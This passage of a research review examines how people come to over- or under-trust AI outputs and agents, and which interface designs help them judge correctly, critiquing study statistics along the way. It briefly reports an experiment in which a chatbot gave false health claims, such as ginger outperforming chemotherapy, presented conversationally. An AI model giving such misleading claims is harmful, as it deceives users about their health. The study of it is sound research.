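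Whether skipping a check is reasonable also depends on how long the check takes and how much harm it could prevent. Suppose reading a command takes ten seconds, a careful reader spots 80% of the harmful ones, and a harmful command takes five hours to repair. If one command in 2,000 is harmful, reading every command saves an average of about seven seconds of repair work per command (0.8 × 18,000 / 2,000), which is less than the time spent reading. If one in 500 is harmful, it saves about 29 seconds, and skipping the check is a mistake. Two developers could therefore both skip the check and trust their agents equally, but only one of them would be relying too much on the agent. Reading is worthwhile at far lower rates of harm when a command could destroy something irreplaceable. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of agents built on its models to be irreversible, so a user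 could read all of those closely without much extra work.

To tell overtrust from earned trust, researchers would need to record where people still check as well as how often. Wu's developers were somewhat selective, since 21% often approved requests to read sensitive files without close review, while 36% did so for access to the internet and other outside services. In Anthropic's wider sample, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. That pattern is worrying if agents fail most on complex tasks, although checking every step also takes longer when there are more steps.

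Researchers could also study how developers react when an agent gets worse. If developers check less because an agent has been reliable, they should check more after an update that introduces errors, mainly on the tasks the update affects. Those who approve out of habit would keep approving. Asking developers at the same time how often they think the agent is wrong would distinguish those who overtrust it from those who know the risk but are tired of checking.

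The remaining difficulty is that serious errors are rare. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, an expert who rechecks 1,000 approvals will find about one, too few to compare developers or track changes over time. Planting harmful requests in real work, with the harmful part disabled, would produce enough cases. But developers who knew about the planted requests would probably read more carefully than usual, and an employer would have to decide whether to tell them.

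## Designs that help users trust the right amount

Designers can easily make people accept more or fewer of a model's outputs. Letting people adjust forecasts slightly made them more likely to use a model, and requiring them to enter a replacement figure whenever they rejected an output made them accept more outputs, both right and wrong. A good design helps people accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones, which is harder to achieve. When a model is usually right, a design that stops people from accepting its errors can still do harm if it makes them reject a few more right outputs.

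### Following what changed

After the 2018 topic-modelling interviews, Renner recommended that such systems keep a history of the model's versions, let users undo saved corrections, and let them freeze topics they were happy with. The history was meant to help people who couldn't remember what the model had looked like. P9, who was unhappy when a good topic changed, came up with the idea of freezing topics.

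The 2020 topic-modelling system included undo, but all three versions had it, so that study can't show how much undo helped. Fang and colleagues tested undo and history together. Twenty people each refined one topic model with a system much like the 2018 one and another with a new system that displayed every earlier version in a "model tree". Users could return to any version, try different corrections from there and compare the results. People's average rating of whether they could remember the model's state before an update was 3.1 out of 5 for the old system and 3.9 for the new one.

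The new system also suggested words and labelled topics, but the tree most likely caused this improvement. The evidence that people ended up with better models is weaker. Satisfaction with the topics rose from 3.2 to 4.0 for one set of documents and from 3.9 to 4.2 for another. Only the first difference was significant, and the reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The study also didn't measure whether people became better at judging when to trust the model over themselves.

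People seem to return to earlier versions of a model when they can. Two researchers used the system for their own projects. One trained 16 models and branched from an earlier version twice, and the other trained 23 and did so five times.

Branches could also help users tell the effects of a correction from chance. A user could return to the version before the correction and apply it again. If the program draws new random numbers, changes that appear both times probably come from the correction, and those that appear only once may be chance. The user would have to wait for a second update, which took about 14 seconds with 8,990 tweets and 34 seconds with 20,000.

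Even with a history, users have to find the differences between versions themselves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians who used an AI system to explore problems and soon had dozens of slightly different experiments. One mathematician had to open each experiment to remember how it differed. The program in *An Interactive Tool for Natural Language Processing on Clinical Text* (2017) puts every prediction that changed after retraining in bold, and it highlights contradictory corrections in red. Bold text would work less well in a topic model where each correction changes about 22 words outside the corrected topic, because the user would have to sort through all of them every time. Users who check only what is in bold will also miss errors that retraining left unchanged.

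Other designs make it easier to reverse an edit. The model editor in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) saves a snapshot and a short description of each edit, and users must examine and confirm all their edits before saving the model. *RaivenTracks* (2026), a system for making charts through conversation, keeps major versions in a tree and has a separate undo button for small adjustments. To find out whether such tools improve users' judgement, researchers would need to count the bad updates people reverse and the good ones they reverse by mistake.

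No comparable test of freezing seems to exist, although users still want something like it. One of the mathematicians complained that asking the AI to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". A program could lock the other functions fairly easily, but topics are harder to lock because they share words. Suppose a user freezes the luggage topic and then adds "time" to the delay topic. The program can either remove "time" from the luggage topic, which breaks the freeze, or leave some occurrences there, which only partly carries out the correction. Freezing also preserves any mistakes the user has overlooked, so it suits topics that the user has checked carefully.

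### Judging the model

Explanations are the most obvious way to help someone judge a model. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested them in active learning, where the model chooses which examples a person should label, usually those it is least sure about. The study compared ordinary active learning with a version that showed the model's prediction and another that also explained it. Explanations helped people adjust their trust to the model's quality and give more detailed feedback, but also made people's judgements more like the model's and the task more work. The model's influence on people's judgements is a particular problem here because their labels become its training data.

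Explanations had mixed results in later experiments. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises work by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with advice from an AI. Adding an analysis written by a language model didn't significantly change their accuracy or either kind of error. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people kept rejecting a model's correct predictions even when these came with explanations.

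In the most encouraging result, Cohen and colleagues found that the best form of support may depend on the task. They gave 100 students visual puzzles and another 80 students reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. The table shows results for groups of 20 students who saw the AI's answer with different kinds of support.

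| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

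On the LSAT questions, people who saw AI-written explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to do better than the AI alone. On the puzzles, the differences between kinds of support weren't significant. In a separate test with 27 students, explanations of puzzle answers raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but left accuracy at about 49%.

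To correct a wrong answer in the LSAT task, a student had to reject it and also find the right one, so the explanations may have helped people solve the questions as well as judge the AI. The paper also reports identical test statistics for corrected errors and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. The gain in accuracy is large, but the evidence that people corrected more errors is weaker.

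The type of task may not explain the contrast either. The two experiments used different AI models, and the probabilities were much less informative on the LSAT, where the AI often gave a wrong answer a very high probability. Showing probabilities like these would mislead people on any task. Designers should therefore check whether a model gives higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones before showing users the probabilities.

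Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever one option was well ahead and kept the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have accepted 95% of the right answers but corrected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (31.2%). They calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule might do less well with new people.

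Even accurate confidence scores can reduce overtrust but increase undertrust. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, the AI was right in six of the ten cases where its confidence averaged 60%, and in nine of the ten where it averaged 90%. People who saw these scores accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who didn't, but rejected more right ones, and their accuracy was not significantly different. Gor and colleagues found that an AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether teams of trivia players switched to its answer, while the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference.

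*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. About 400 people answered LSAT questions and estimated quantities in pictures, such as the number of jellybeans. Everyone answered, saw the advice, then answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw the words that the model had given a low probability in red or pink. A third saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

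| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting improbable words and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, but not significantly. If the figures are accurate, highlighting could easily do more harm than good. For example, if the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, highlighting would stop people accepting about four wrong answers but make them reject about 11 right ones. Part of the problem may be that a highlighted word doesn't always mark a doubtful claim, since a word can be improbable simply because the model could have phrased the sentence differently.

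Only the reminder improved both rates, and the evidence for it is thin. Neither improvement was statistically significant by itself. The researchers found a significant benefit when they combined the two rates into a ratio (p = 0.04), but this was one of 36 comparisons with plain advice, and the benefit didn't appear in the estimation task. They also expect that people would learn to ignore a reminder they saw every time.

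A breakdown of accuracy by type of task could reduce both errors by showing people where to check. Ma and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues, who showed users short descriptions of where a model did well or badly. The descriptions helped people recognise its failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

For example, a hypothetical filter sorts 1,000 messages and gets 90% right. It is right on 95% of the 900 ordinary messages but only 45% of the 100 messages from banks. A user who knows only the overall figure has no reason to check the bank messages first. If the filter also shows its accuracy for each type of message, the user can check those 100 and find 55 of the filter's 100 errors.

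In interactive machine learning, the program would have to recalculate these figures after every update. It would also need a small set of messages that someone had checked separately, because comparing the model with the user's own decisions would miss any errors the user had accepted.

### Judging oneself

Better information about the model won't help someone who misjudges their own answers. Ma and colleagues tried three remedies with 241 people who were guessing incomes without an AI:

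- Some had to name features that might favour the opposite answer and the likeliest reason they could be wrong.
- Some could bet up to ten coins on each guess.
- Some practised on 20 extra cases, learned after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had fitted the result, and then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

Considering the opposite and getting feedback both improved calibration, but betting didn't. Considering the opposite was more tiring than the other methods. People who had no help were worse calibrated than those in the two successful groups, yet thought their confidence was more appropriate. Users who need this kind of help may therefore not ask for it.

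The researchers then tested feedback with 117 people who had an AI's advice. Those who had received feedback made fewer mistakes when the AI was right, and about as many as the others when it was wrong. The feedback may have reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance. But the practice cases also seem to have made people better at guessing incomes, since their answers were more accurate even before they saw the advice. Given how Ma and colleagues scored underreliance, better guessing alone would have lowered the rate.

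When people initially disagreed with the AI, the feedback group switched to the AI's answer about as often as the other group and was no more likely to end up right. The clearest sign of better judgement is that people in the feedback group sided more often with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This also led them to make more errors than the other group when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. A further experiment could separate better calibration from practice by giving a comparison group the same 20 cases and answers without feedback on confidence.

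The benefit of one feedback session may also not last. Colombatto and colleagues found that confidence was less closely related to accuracy among people who had asked an AI for advice. In the experiment where people's confidence moved towards an AI's, continued feedback reduced that shift. Occasional test cases during normal use might therefore work better than a single training session.

Training that concentrates on an AI's mistakes may lead people to trust it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) had people practise finding faults in an AI's advice. Participants, especially the less competent ones, tended to underestimate the AI. The paper also warns that the order of the examples may bias people. A practice set should probably contain a realistic share of errors in mixed order. Active learning makes this difficult because it often selects the cases the model is least sure about, which are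 likely to contain more errors than usual.

Feedback also requires known right answers. A mail program could ask its user to sort some old messages whose category is certain, but a topic model has no right answers to check against. Considering the opposite would still work with a topic model. Before adding a word to a topic, for instance, the user could look for documents that use it in another sense.

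### Thinking before accepting

People who answer before seeing the model's answer can compare the two. Earlier experiments suggest that answering first reduces overreliance, but much overreliance remains. Everyone in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* answered first, and those who saw plain advice still accepted 56% of the wrong LSAT advice that differed from their own answer. No group saw the advice straight away, so the experiment doesn't show how much answering first helped.

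Users who answer before seeing the model's answer also have to do the work the model was supposed to save them. A mail filter could limit this extra work by hiding its decisions on only a random 20 of every 1,000 messages until the user had sorted them. Disagreements between the user and the filter would show the user where to look more closely, but not which of them was right.

Extra time alone seems to do little. On the estimation task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people who had to work out the final answer spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, as people who saw the advice in full. If any movement towards the advice counts as accepting it, they accepted less of the unhelpful advice (57% against 85%) but rejected much more of the helpful advice (33% against 9%). In Renner's 2018 interviews, P5 thought a ten-second wait would make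 it easier to notice that the model had changed, but participants in the 2020 study disliked slow updates most.

Designers can also make people answer a question before they accept an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such interruptions reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People tended to dislike the most effective interruptions.

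Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that only identified assumptions had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, and did not find the work more demanding.

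The paper concludes that looking for assumptions was the most effective exercise for reducing overreliance. However, the group that did this exercise did significantly better only than the group that considered "what if" changes, which had the highest overreliance. The assumptions group did not differ significantly from the group that had no exercise. The result may therefore be due as much to a poor "what if" exercise as to a good assumptions exercise. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful, so designers can't rely on users' preferences to choose between such exercises.

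Verification tools go further by giving people new evidence. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a health assistant. The chatbot gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy, and people found it more credible when it was more conversational. One group saw only a small warning icon, a second could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click it before continuing, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button.

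Trust fell among people who clicked to check the answer, but not among those who only saw the icon. Nearly half of those who had the option clicked, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with. The group that had to click avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't report its results separately. Because the chatbot's information was false, the experiment can't show whether the tool would also make people doubt correct answers.

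In principle, a verification tool can help users both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but this depends on how often it flags right answers by mistake. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a tool flags 90% of the wrong ones. If it also flags 5% of the right answers, a user who rejects everything it flags will avoid 18 errors and lose 4 right answers. If it flags 25% of the right answers, the user will lose 20 and would have done better by accepting every answer.

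Topic models already contain the evidence for such a check. P10 looked for added words in a topic's documents, and a program could show those documents automatically before applying a correction. Fang and colleagues give the example of a user who adds "apple" to a technology topic when the documents use the word for the fruit. The documents would show the user that the correction was wrong. If they were about the company, the user would have good reason to keep the correction even if it had little effect on the model.
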